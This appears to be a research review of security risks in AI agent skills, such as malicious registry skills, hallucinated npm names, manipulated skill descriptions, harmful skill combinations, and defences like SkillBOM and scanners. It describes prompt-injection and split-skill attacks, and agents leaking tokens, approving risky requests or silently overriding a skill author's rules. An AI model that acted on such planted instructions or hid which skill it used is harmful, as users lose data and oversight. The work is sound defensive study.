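When a registry finds a malicious skill, checking its near-copies makes sense, but deleting them automatically would be a mistake. Zhu and colleagues identified 22 skills that installed the ClawHavoc campaign's password-stealing program. Most of their near-copies shared the ordinary part of the skill but lacked the malware, presumably because the attackers had added it to harmless skills that other people had also copied.

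Copying a skill can also spread a dependency on a package that doesn't exist. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced one case for the security firm Aikido. In October 2025, someone added 47 skills written by a language model to a GitHub repository. At least two of them had the agent run react-codeshift, an npm package that didn't exist. The model had apparently blended the names of two real packages. By January 2026 the name had spread to 237 repositories, mostly through direct copies, though one was a Japanese translation.

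Eriksen registered the name and published an empty package under it. After the first day's automated downloads, the package still received one to four downloads a day, which he attributes to agents following the skills. An attacker who had registered the name first could have run code on the machines that downloaded the package.

A scanner can catch this kind of risk if the package is in the skill's own file. Snyk's *react-modernization* (2026) audited a skill with the same name as one of those two and gave it a medium-risk warning because it runs code from outside sources. A skill that only refers to react-modernization would presumably not get that warning.

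### How an agent picks among similar skills

Agents can choose skills reliably by name and description when there are only a few. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports a test in which the choice was right 96% to 98% of the time with 16 to 32 skills, but only 64% of the time with 256. Newer models seem to fail differently. In *Skill-Use* (2026), which tested models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, agents with larger libraries rarely picked the wrong skill but more often used none.

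When an agent skips skills, less of a dependency chain also takes effect. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026), the plan for an experiment that has no results yet, calculates that if a task needs four skills and the agent opens each with a probability of 60%, independently of the others, it will open all four only about 13% of the time.

Adding a skill can make an agent less likely to use a similar one that is already installed. In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied skills in 20,947 public repositories and estimated that nearly one in four installed skills sits alongside another that does the same job. They then tested 312 such pairs in Claude Code with three models. Adding the similar skill reduced the agent's use of the original by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points for an unrelated skill.

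A user would rarely notice the switch, because the agents completed just as many tasks and their final replies named the similar skill in only 0.9% of the runs where they used it instead. In one case, the original skill saved notes on unfinished work, and its author had forbidden any change to the project's version history. The agent used a skill with a similar name, committed the work to the history, and didn't mention which skill it had followed. All these skills were meant to be helpful, but a malicious one could also take over a task without the user noticing.

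Some products have fixed rules for skills with identical names, but the rules differ. If a user's personal skill has the same name as one in the project, Claude Code gives priority to the personal skill. Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot's command-line tool prefer the project's, and Codex lists both. The same name can therefore lead to different skills in different products. Despite Claude Code's rule, models in Claude Code read the overridden skill's files in 29.2% of runs.

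Skill authors can also use the description to influence which skill an agent chooses. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that nothing verifies that a skill's instructions match its description. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) made copies of 100 skills from ClawHub that differed only in one sentence added to the description, such as a claim that the skill was especially capable, trustworthy or well maintained. Agents choosing between the original and the copy picked the copy in 77.6% of trials, averaged over four models, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the added sentence had no effect. Real agents usually have more than two candidates, so the advantage in practice could differ.

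The wording can also be much less obvious. In *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adjusted a skill's description and ready-made prompts, like those people copy from prompt-sharing sites, to fit each other. Across eight models, this raised the share of runs in which the agent chose the target skill from 15.2% to 63.5%. Human reviewers blocked this material in 2.9% of judgments, compared with 91.4% when the text openly steered the agent to the skill. The attack works only if the user has already installed the skill and uses one of the attacker's prompts, which makes it less practical than the added sentence.

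Users who know which skill they want can enforce that choice. In another of Yan and colleagues' experiments, a small program blocked the agent's first attempt to open the similar skill, and the agent switched to the intended one in 96% of cases. This wouldn't help a user who doesn't know the similar skill is there.

### A bill of materials for skills

Software companies track hidden dependencies with a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of everything in a program. The tools that produce these lists mostly read package manifests, so they miss most of what a skill depends on. Jia and colleagues propose a version for skills called a SkillBOM. It covers skills and online services as well as packages, shows which component depends on which, and gives each skill its own identifier, so two skills with the same name can be told apart. It also works with the two main formats, SPDX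 and CycloneDX.

With such lists, a registry that learned of a malicious skill could find every skill that depends on it. Jia and colleagues recommend an audit command that would warn users about dangerous dependencies, as npm's does for packages. Bhardwaj proposes a dependency graph that also records the capabilities each version of a skill needs. An installer could then reject a version that needs more access than the user allows in their policy, before anything reaches the user's computer.

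The main difficulty is that skills describe their dependencies in prose. A program has to interpret the sentence to tell whether a mention is a dependency, and the Windows 95 skill shows that it can get this badly wrong. A list that treats every recommended alternative as a requirement would produce warnings about components that no agent ever loads. A program may also have to guess which skill a name refers to. When several fit equally well, SkillDepAnalyzer picks the one whose repository has the most stars, but the agent may find a different one on the user's machine.

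Jia and colleagues suggest that registries require a manifest in which authors separately list the skills, packages and services their skill depends on, with sources and versions. This would work well for honest, careful authors. Package manifests tend to be fairly complete because a program often won't run if its author leaves something out. But an agent can fetch whatever a skill's prose mentions, so the skill may work with an incomplete manifest, and a dishonest author can omit the dependency that matters. A registry could catch some omissions by comparing each manifest with the output of a program like SkillDepAnalyzer.

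Even a complete list of what a skill brings in can't show what an online service will deliver later. The list for AIR's test skill would have contained the same web address before and after the company changed the page.

A list made in advance also can't show which components an agent will use. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a separate bill of materials for each run, which records the skills that were available, the ones the agent activated, and their versions and sources. This record comes too late to prevent harm, but if a skill later turns out to be malicious, a company could use it to find the runs that involved the skill and work out which passwords and files may have been exposed.

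## Whether skills that are safe alone stay safe together

Composition risk is the risk of harm that becomes possible only when an agent uses several skills together that are each acceptable alone. A dependency graph covers skills that refer to one another, but an agent can also combine skills written independently. Suppose a user installs one skill for reading expense files and another for posting updates to a website. The first cannot send anything out and the second never opens the expenses, but an agent that has both can read the expenses and post them, perhaps because someone planted an instruction in an email. Checking the skills one at a time would reveal no reason for a registry to reject either.

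Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, put the logic in mathematical terms. They describe a skill by its capabilities and define its capability space, G, as every sequence of steps an agent could build from them. Two skills together have the sequences of both, plus some extra ones, E:

G(A and B) = G(A) ∪ G(B) ∪ E

If skill A can only read and skill B can only send, each has one sequence of its own. Together they have two more, "read, then send" and "send, then read", and only "read, then send" can leak a file. If every sequence available to the pair is harmless, then A and B are each safe alone. But two safe skills can be unsafe together, because combining them may add a harmful sequence that checking each skill alone would miss.

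The proof treats a skill as a bundle of capabilities, but a skill also contains instructions, which can restrain an agent as well as enable it. A guard skill might stop an agent from following a malicious one, making the set safer than the malicious skill alone. The proof therefore covers what an agent could do with a set of skills, and only experiments can establish how often it does so.

### How many pairs look risky

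Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, tried to count the risky combinations of skills on ClawHub. Their program, SkillReact, searches each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as starting other programs, and checks for ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data out. A skill fails if it has a forbidden combination by itself. SkillReact flags a pair if both skills pass alone but have a forbidden combination together.

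Of 1,520 skills, 651 passed individually, and these form 211,575 possible pairs. SkillReact flagged 47,075 of the pairs (22.25%). In nearly three quarters of the flagged pairs, one skill could read files and the other could send data out.

Most of the flags were false alarms, since SkillReact matches words and code patterns and may treat a web address in the documentation as an ability to send data. The researchers sampled 200 flags, each covering one pair and one forbidden combination. Two language models judged every flag, and then a person made the final decision. After weighting for how common each combination was, an estimated 18.2% of the flags were real risks, with an uncertainty range of about 11% to 27%.

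Applying that rate to the flagged pairs suggests that about 4% of all pairs are risky. This assumes that when a pair matches several combinations, the matches are all real or all false. Without that assumption, the estimated share could be as high as 6.78%.

The audit has two other weaknesses. The auditor saw both models' answers before deciding, and agreed with them in all 159 cases where the models agreed with each other. The models may have been right, or their answers may have influenced the auditor. A risk also counted as "real" if both skills had the capabilities and harm was plausible, even if nobody had demonstrated the harm.

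If a person has 20 skills that all pass alone, about eight of the 190 possible pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2) would be risky at the 4% rate. *CompoSkill* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number at 10 to 20 skills for a professional role, so 20 is not an extreme case. But 57% of the skills didn't pass alone. In a random draw of 20 from the whole collection, only about 35 of the 190 pairs would consist of two passing skills, and one or two of those would be risky. Each of the other 155 or so pairs would include a skill that already had a forbidden combination by itself, which is arguably the more pressing problem.

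Real skill collections aren't random. An accountant's skills may well combine access to private files with access to outside services more often than a random set would. Risky pairs also cluster, because one skill that sends data out can form a risky pair with every skill that reads files. Some users could therefore have no risky pairs and others dozens.

### Three ways one skill affects another

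An agent may never use a risky pair of skills in the same task, or may use both without causing harm. Xie and colleagues account for both possibilities when they measure the risk of a path, which is a sequence of skills in which the output of one affects the next. They define this risk as the probability that the agent follows the path times the probability that following it leads to harm. If an agent followed a path in 40% of tasks and a quarter of those runs ended in harm, the risk would be 10%.

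SCR-Bench covers three mechanisms. In capability flow, one skill finds a target and another acts on it. The benchmark has 150 such pairs, in which the first skill only looks things up and the second can make changes, such as to permissions or network settings. A run counted as harmful only if the second skill acted on the same target that the first had found. When the agent had both skills, 33.6% of runs were harmful, compared with 1.4% when it had only the second and none when it had only the first.

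In **trust transfer**, one skill's approval makes a later step look legitimate. Agents could install a harmful skill from a simulated marketplace, and on average they did so in 1.1% of trials without a favorable review from another skill and 83.9% of trials with one.

In **authorization confusion**, the agent mistakes advice for permission. In a test of 118 risky requests in areas such as finance, privacy and hiring, agents approved 15.7% after reading something unrelated and 34.0% after another skill had assessed the request favorably without approving it.

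The table gives the results by model. A dash means that Xie and colleagues did not report that test for the model.

| Model | Capability flow, both skills | Harmful skill installed after a favorable review | Risky requests approved, unrelated text | Risky requests approved, favorable assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | – | 2.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
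| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 2.0% | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 8.7% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.0% | 97.8% | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% | 19.4% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 91.5% | – | 26.9% | 43.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | – | – | 47.3% | 88.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.5% | – | 10.5% | 17.4% |
| GLM-5 | 26.4% | – | 20.1% | 52.9% |

A model that resists one mechanism may still fail on another. Opus 4.5 never completed a harmful capability flow in the main test, but it installed the harmful skill every time another skill had endorsed it. GPT-5.4's results were nearly as uneven. Newer models aren't always safer, and GPT-5.5 completed about eleven times as many harmful capability flows as GPT-5.4.

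The low baselines for capability flow are partly a result of how it is scored. An agent with only the second skill has no target from the first to act on, and an agent with only the first has no ready-made way to act. The comparison is good evidence that many agents will connect two skills when they have both, but much weaker evidence that an agent with an ordinary shell and neither skill would have been safe.

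The rise in approvals in the authorization result can't be an effect of combining skills, because it occurred in a condition with no first skill, where the agent just read an ordinary description of the task. Approvals rose from 15.7% to 27.0%, which the paper's abstract presents as a 71.8% increase.

For 52 of the requests, the researchers could also test the effect of a skill passing on plain findings without a favorable judgment. Agents approved 14.6% of these requests after unrelated text, 18.4% after plain findings, 35.1% after the ordinary task description and 39.6% after a favorable assessment. Plain findings therefore had little effect, and a favorable assessment raised approval only a few points above the rate for the task description alone.

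### What skills add to an agent that has a shell

A second experiment in SkillReact counts against the paper's concern that skills that are safe alone can be unsafe together. Six models from several Chinese developers received the same direct request to download and run a program, and only the installed skills varied. The models complied in 17 of 18 runs with no skills installed, and in 11 of 18 with a pair that SkillReact had flagged for this kind of harm. They complied in 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and in 11 or 12 of 18 with either skill from the flagged pair installed alone.

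An agent with a shell can already read files, contact websites and start programs, so a skill that provides one of these capabilities often gives the agent nothing new. This suggests that the skills' combined capabilities matter much less than what the sandbox and permissions allow.

The experiment was limited because the models answered in text and had no tools. The request was also openly risky, so the test measured whether a model obeys such a request, whereas the worry about combining skills is that an agent will do something its user never asked for.

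Wang and colleagues gave three Claude models real tools and the same request, and the results varied widely by model. Haiku 4.5 issued commands to download and run the program in all nine runs, Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine, and Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight and refused in one. The researchers didn't repeat the comparison with and without skills for these models.

Zhou and colleagues' study seems to be stronger evidence that how skills are combined matters. Their system, CRIME, starts from a harmful goal, such as stealing credentials, and searches 4,000 public skills for pairs that could achieve it together. It chose 70 pairs for each of eight goals. About 98% of the chosen skills passed each of three scanners. In one example, the first skill loads a program's settings, including its access keys, and the second sends data to a web address.

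The researchers then gave the agent a task that hinted at how the two skills could work together. Without any changes to the skills, the harm occurred in 27.9% of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% with GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model.

In this setup, the attacker picks the skills and writes the user's task. Someone with that much control could just give the agent a harmful task, so they hardly need a special pair of skills. The test with a completely harmless task is fairer. In that test, the chosen pairs still caused harm in 17.0% of runs, compared with 3.1% for random pairs and 7.1% for pairs picked because their subject matched the goal.

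That gap suggests that the particular skills matter. But Zhou and colleagues report no runs with only one of the skills or with none, so a single skill might have caused some of the harm. An ordinary user's skills will also be more like the random pairs than like pairs an attacker searched for.

If an agent's shell already provides most of the capabilities, combining skills must add something else. A good candidate is borrowed trust, which a shell doesn't provide. In SCR-Bench, telling an agent that a doubtful skill had passed a security review raised installations from almost none to more than four in five. This could happen in practice, since some malicious skills on ClawHub posed as security scanners. However, Xie and colleagues didn't compare the review with an equally confident note on a web page, so the effect might come from endorsements in general.

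Skills that are safe alone may also become unsafe together when one passes information to the next. The first skill can show the agent a target, a false claim or a stranger's text that the agent would not otherwise have seen. A skill that the user has connected to an account may also give the agent access that its shell lacked.

### Weaknesses between honest skills

Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026), in *Scan Before You Install*, looked for composite vulnerabilities among published skills. They define these as weaknesses that arise from the interaction of two or more skills that are harmless, or nearly so, by themselves. The skills may interact through shared files, through the text the agent is working with, or by running one after the other.

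In one example, a backup skill copies a user's access keys into a shared folder. A debugging skill uploads recent files from the same folder to a public site because its author, a different developer, assumed the folder would hold only diagnostic logs. Both authors made reasonable choices, but an attacker who can get the agent to run the skills in that order can make the keys public.

In a scan of 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contain skills, researchers confirmed 41 distinct vulnerabilities within single skills and only two between skills. In the first of these two, one skill searches old conversations and another sends Slack messages. If an attacker planted text in an earlier conversation, the agent may retrieve it and send a message the user never authorized. In the second, one skill monitors news feeds and another tests connections using a stored access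 token. An attacker's feed item can lead the agent to send the token to the attacker.

They tried both on copies of the skills with fake credentials, letting the agents run shell commands without asking. These are the runs in which the attack worked:

| Model | Unauthorized Slack message | Token sent to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 2 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| GLM-5 | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

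Two vulnerabilities is far fewer than SkillReact's estimate would predict. The 1,587 skills form about 1.26 million pairs, and 4% of those would be around 50,000. The two studies examined different collections, but the gap probably comes mostly from how they define a risk. SkillReact requires only the right capabilities and a plausible harm. Gandhi and colleagues required evidence that one skill's output reaches the other and leads to an action the user didn't authorize, and then a working attack. Their scanner may also have missed some weaknesses, and nobody knows how many the collection contains. Even so, demonstrable weaknesses between popular skills seem to be rare.

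In both cases, the attacker changes neither skill but needs the agent to read text they wrote. The risk of combining non-malicious skills is therefore often that an ordinary prompt injection can do more damage. Models that ignore planted text will avoid much of this risk. GPT-5.2-Codex recognized the planted message and refused to follow it in 10 of the 12 Slack runs.

CompoSkill also depends on planted text. It installed popular ClawHub skills to suit 76 professional roles and planted a harmful instruction in material the agent read while working. GPT-5.4 carried out the harm least often, in 15.2% of runs on one agent program and 12.1% on another. DeepSeek-V4 did so in about 46% of runs on both.

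Longer chains of skills were not always more dangerous. With DeepSeek-V4, the average success rate rose from 35.2% for two skills to 55.4% for three, then fell to 37.8%, 33.6% and 21.8% for four, five and six. Liu, Jiang and colleagues suggest that a middle step, such as formatting a report, makes the final step look routine, but that each additional step gives the agent another chance to fail.

Risk can grow quickly with the number of skills because each added skill creates many more possible paths. Xie and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one path leads to harm as 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*, where *r* is the average risk of a path and *N* is the number of paths. Twenty skills can form 380 ordered paths of two skills and 6,840 of three. If each path had a risk of 0.01%, the chance of harm would be about 4% from the two-skill paths and 50% from the three-skill ones.

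The formula treats every path as a separate chance of harm, and Xie and colleagues present it only as a rough approximation. An agent working on one task follows a few paths at most, and CompoSkill's results suggest that the average risk falls once a path has more than three skills. The formula is therefore a poor way to estimate anyone's actual risk, though it is still a good reason not to keep dozens of unused skills active.

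### Skills that attackers design to work together

An attacker who publishes several skills can design them to cause harm together. In *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) split a harmful goal over two or more skills from one publisher, so that each change had an innocent explanation. In one case, an agent used three such skills to summarize a company's earnings call. Its memo gave a "Buy/Hold" recommendation and omitted that the company had 11 weeks of cash left.

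These attacks succeeded in 89.4% of runs on average, across eight models and three agent programs. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model, but the attacks still succeeded in 76.5% of its runs. The average is high partly because the researchers kept only the 213 cases that had already worked in testing, but it does show that agents do not reliably notice this kind of manipulation by themselves.

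The harm depended on the combination. When the researchers undid just one of the changes in a set of three skills, the attack's success rate dropped to between 13% and 18%. Since the attacks needed several of the attacker's skills on the same computer, a user who installs a publisher's whole bundle with one click is more exposed than someone who picks skills from different authors. The earnings-call attack needed no forbidden combination of capabilities, so a check like SkillReact's would miss it.

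The skills can also run on different days, because agents save files, notes and database records that a later session may use after the original conversation is gone. Liao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition*, built 270 test cases in which an agent does half of a job with one skill, then does the other half with a second skill in a fresh session. The attacker controls both skills, and only the saved files carry over.

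One skill can compromise a later task by storing an instruction for later, mixing in data that the later task has no right to use, or recording something false. In one example of a false record, the first skill marks customers' problems as resolved whenever a workaround exists. In the next session, the agent writes a help page announcing a fix that nobody has made.

Attack success rates ranged from 46.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 77.4% for GPT-5.3-Codex, but these include some runs in which the harm didn't depend on the saved files. Counting only harm that came through the files as intended, the overall rate was 50.2%, and false records were the most effective kind, at 61.0%. An agent has little reason to doubt a false record, since nothing in it looks like a command.

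In 53% of all runs, the agent finished the user's task and also achieved the attacker's goal, so a user who checked only that the work was done would often miss the attack. Removing the first skill after the first session wouldn't help much, because the poisoned file would remain.

The studies show that an attacker can split a harmful plan across skills so that checking each one separately finds little. Neither is evidence that skills written in good faith become dangerous together. In Liao and colleagues' test, both skills contain the attacker's changes, and a careful reader of the second might notice an instruction to carry out any request in the file.

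### Checking the installed set

A registry can't test every combination. A catalog of 67,000 skills has more than two billion pairs, and the registry doesn't have a list of the skills each user has installed. The user's agent does, so it makes sense for the agent to check each new skill against those already installed.

SkillReact includes an installation check that takes less than a millisecond. It combines the capabilities of the installed skills with those of the new one and compares the total with ten forbidden combinations. It blocks the installation if the new skill creates a critical combination and warns the user if the combination is less serious.

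Making the check fast also makes it less useful, because it reports a combination only if the installed set didn't already have it. More than half of the ClawHub skills had a forbidden combination by themselves, so many users' sets would contain the common ones after a few installations, leaving the check little to report. A second mode lists risky pairs instead, but based on the audit's figures, about four in five of its warnings would be false.

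Gandhi and colleagues' scanner maps which skills read and write the same files, share settings or call each other by name. A language model proposes further links that appear only in the skills' prose. The scanner drops a warning unless another pass finds quotable evidence in the skills' files for every step of the suspected path.

They tested it on 1,325 sets of skills adapted from SCR-Bench, about half of them risky:

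| Method | Risky sets caught | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues' scanner | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| SkillsGuard, pattern search | 82.5% | 88.6% |
| A language model that reads the whole set | 98.4% | 64.5% |

The language model alone missed few risky sets but wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless ones. Adding the mapping and the evidence requirement cut false alarms from 362 to 9. The model is still needed. In a test on two of the three mechanisms, the version without it caught 54.7% of the risky sets and none of those involving authorization confusion.

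This result probably overstates how well the scanner works, because two of its seven rules look for one skill passing a target or a decision to another, which is close to how SCR-Bench defines its mechanisms. At the scanner's false-alarm rate of 1.4%, someone who adds a skill now and then would rarely see a false warning, but a check of every pair in the researchers' GitHub collection would produce about 17,000, too many to review.

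Attackers can still evade scanners that check a set of skills together. Zhu and colleagues gave three scanners all the skills of an attack at once, and the scanners approved 81.7% to 83.0% of the sets, only slightly below the 82.7% to 88.2% they had approved before the sets were modified. Zhu and colleagues also designed a scanner to detect these attacks. It uses a language model to describe each skill's behavior, chain the descriptions together and generate a scenario in which the result would be unsafe. This scanner cut approvals by more than 30 percentage points for attacks in which each skill builds on the last, but was less effective when the skills contributed separate pieces.

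Removing every skill that looks suspicious on its own doesn't make the remaining skills safe together. In CompoSkill, the agent carried sensitive material through a complete chain of skills in 63.2% of runs with no scanner. With everything a scanner flagged removed, it still did so in 31.6% to 40.8% of runs, depending on the scanner. The strictest scanner also lowered the agent's score on legitimate work from 0.69 to 0.60.

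### Checking what passes between skills

A run-time check can examine the path the agent is taking, which can only be predicted at installation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent should ask the user before moving data from a skill that reads files to an unrelated skill with network access. This is the right moment to ask, but frequent requests would add to approval fatigue.

Approvals work better when they cover one narrow action. To fix the Slack weakness, Gandhi and colleagues' program considered eight other skills for sending Slack messages. Three had no approval step, one made it optional, and two relied on telling the agent to ask the user, an instruction that planted text could override. Another worked only in OpenClaw. The program chose a skill published by Slack, which sends messages through a separate tool. The user can require approval for that tool and still let the agent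 run ordinary shell commands without asking.

SkillRelayGuard, a defense by Liao and colleagues, deals with files that outlive a session. After each session, a language model works out which skills influenced which saved files, and the program stores this record where the agent can't change it. When the agent later opens one of the files, the program tells it where the contents came from and that nothing in the file can give it new permissions. Before certain actions, such as submitting a report, a separate model compares the action with the user's request and the original documents and advises the agent, which makes the final decision.

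In tests with three agent programs, the attack success rate fell from 69.5% to 10.9%. The agents also completed 87.5% of the users' tasks, up from 79.6%, which is unusual for a defense. The guard used only 4.3% of the tokens the system processed. Giving the agent the file's history and reviewing the agent's actions worked better together than either alone.

The test favored the guard in that GPT-5.4 both reviewed the agent's actions as part of the defense and judged whether each attack had succeeded, so the reviewer and the judge could share blind spots. The reviewer also checks only actions that go through the interfaces the program monitors, so a script that sends data by another route would presumably escape review. The agent makes the final decision, so the guard depends on the agent following good advice.
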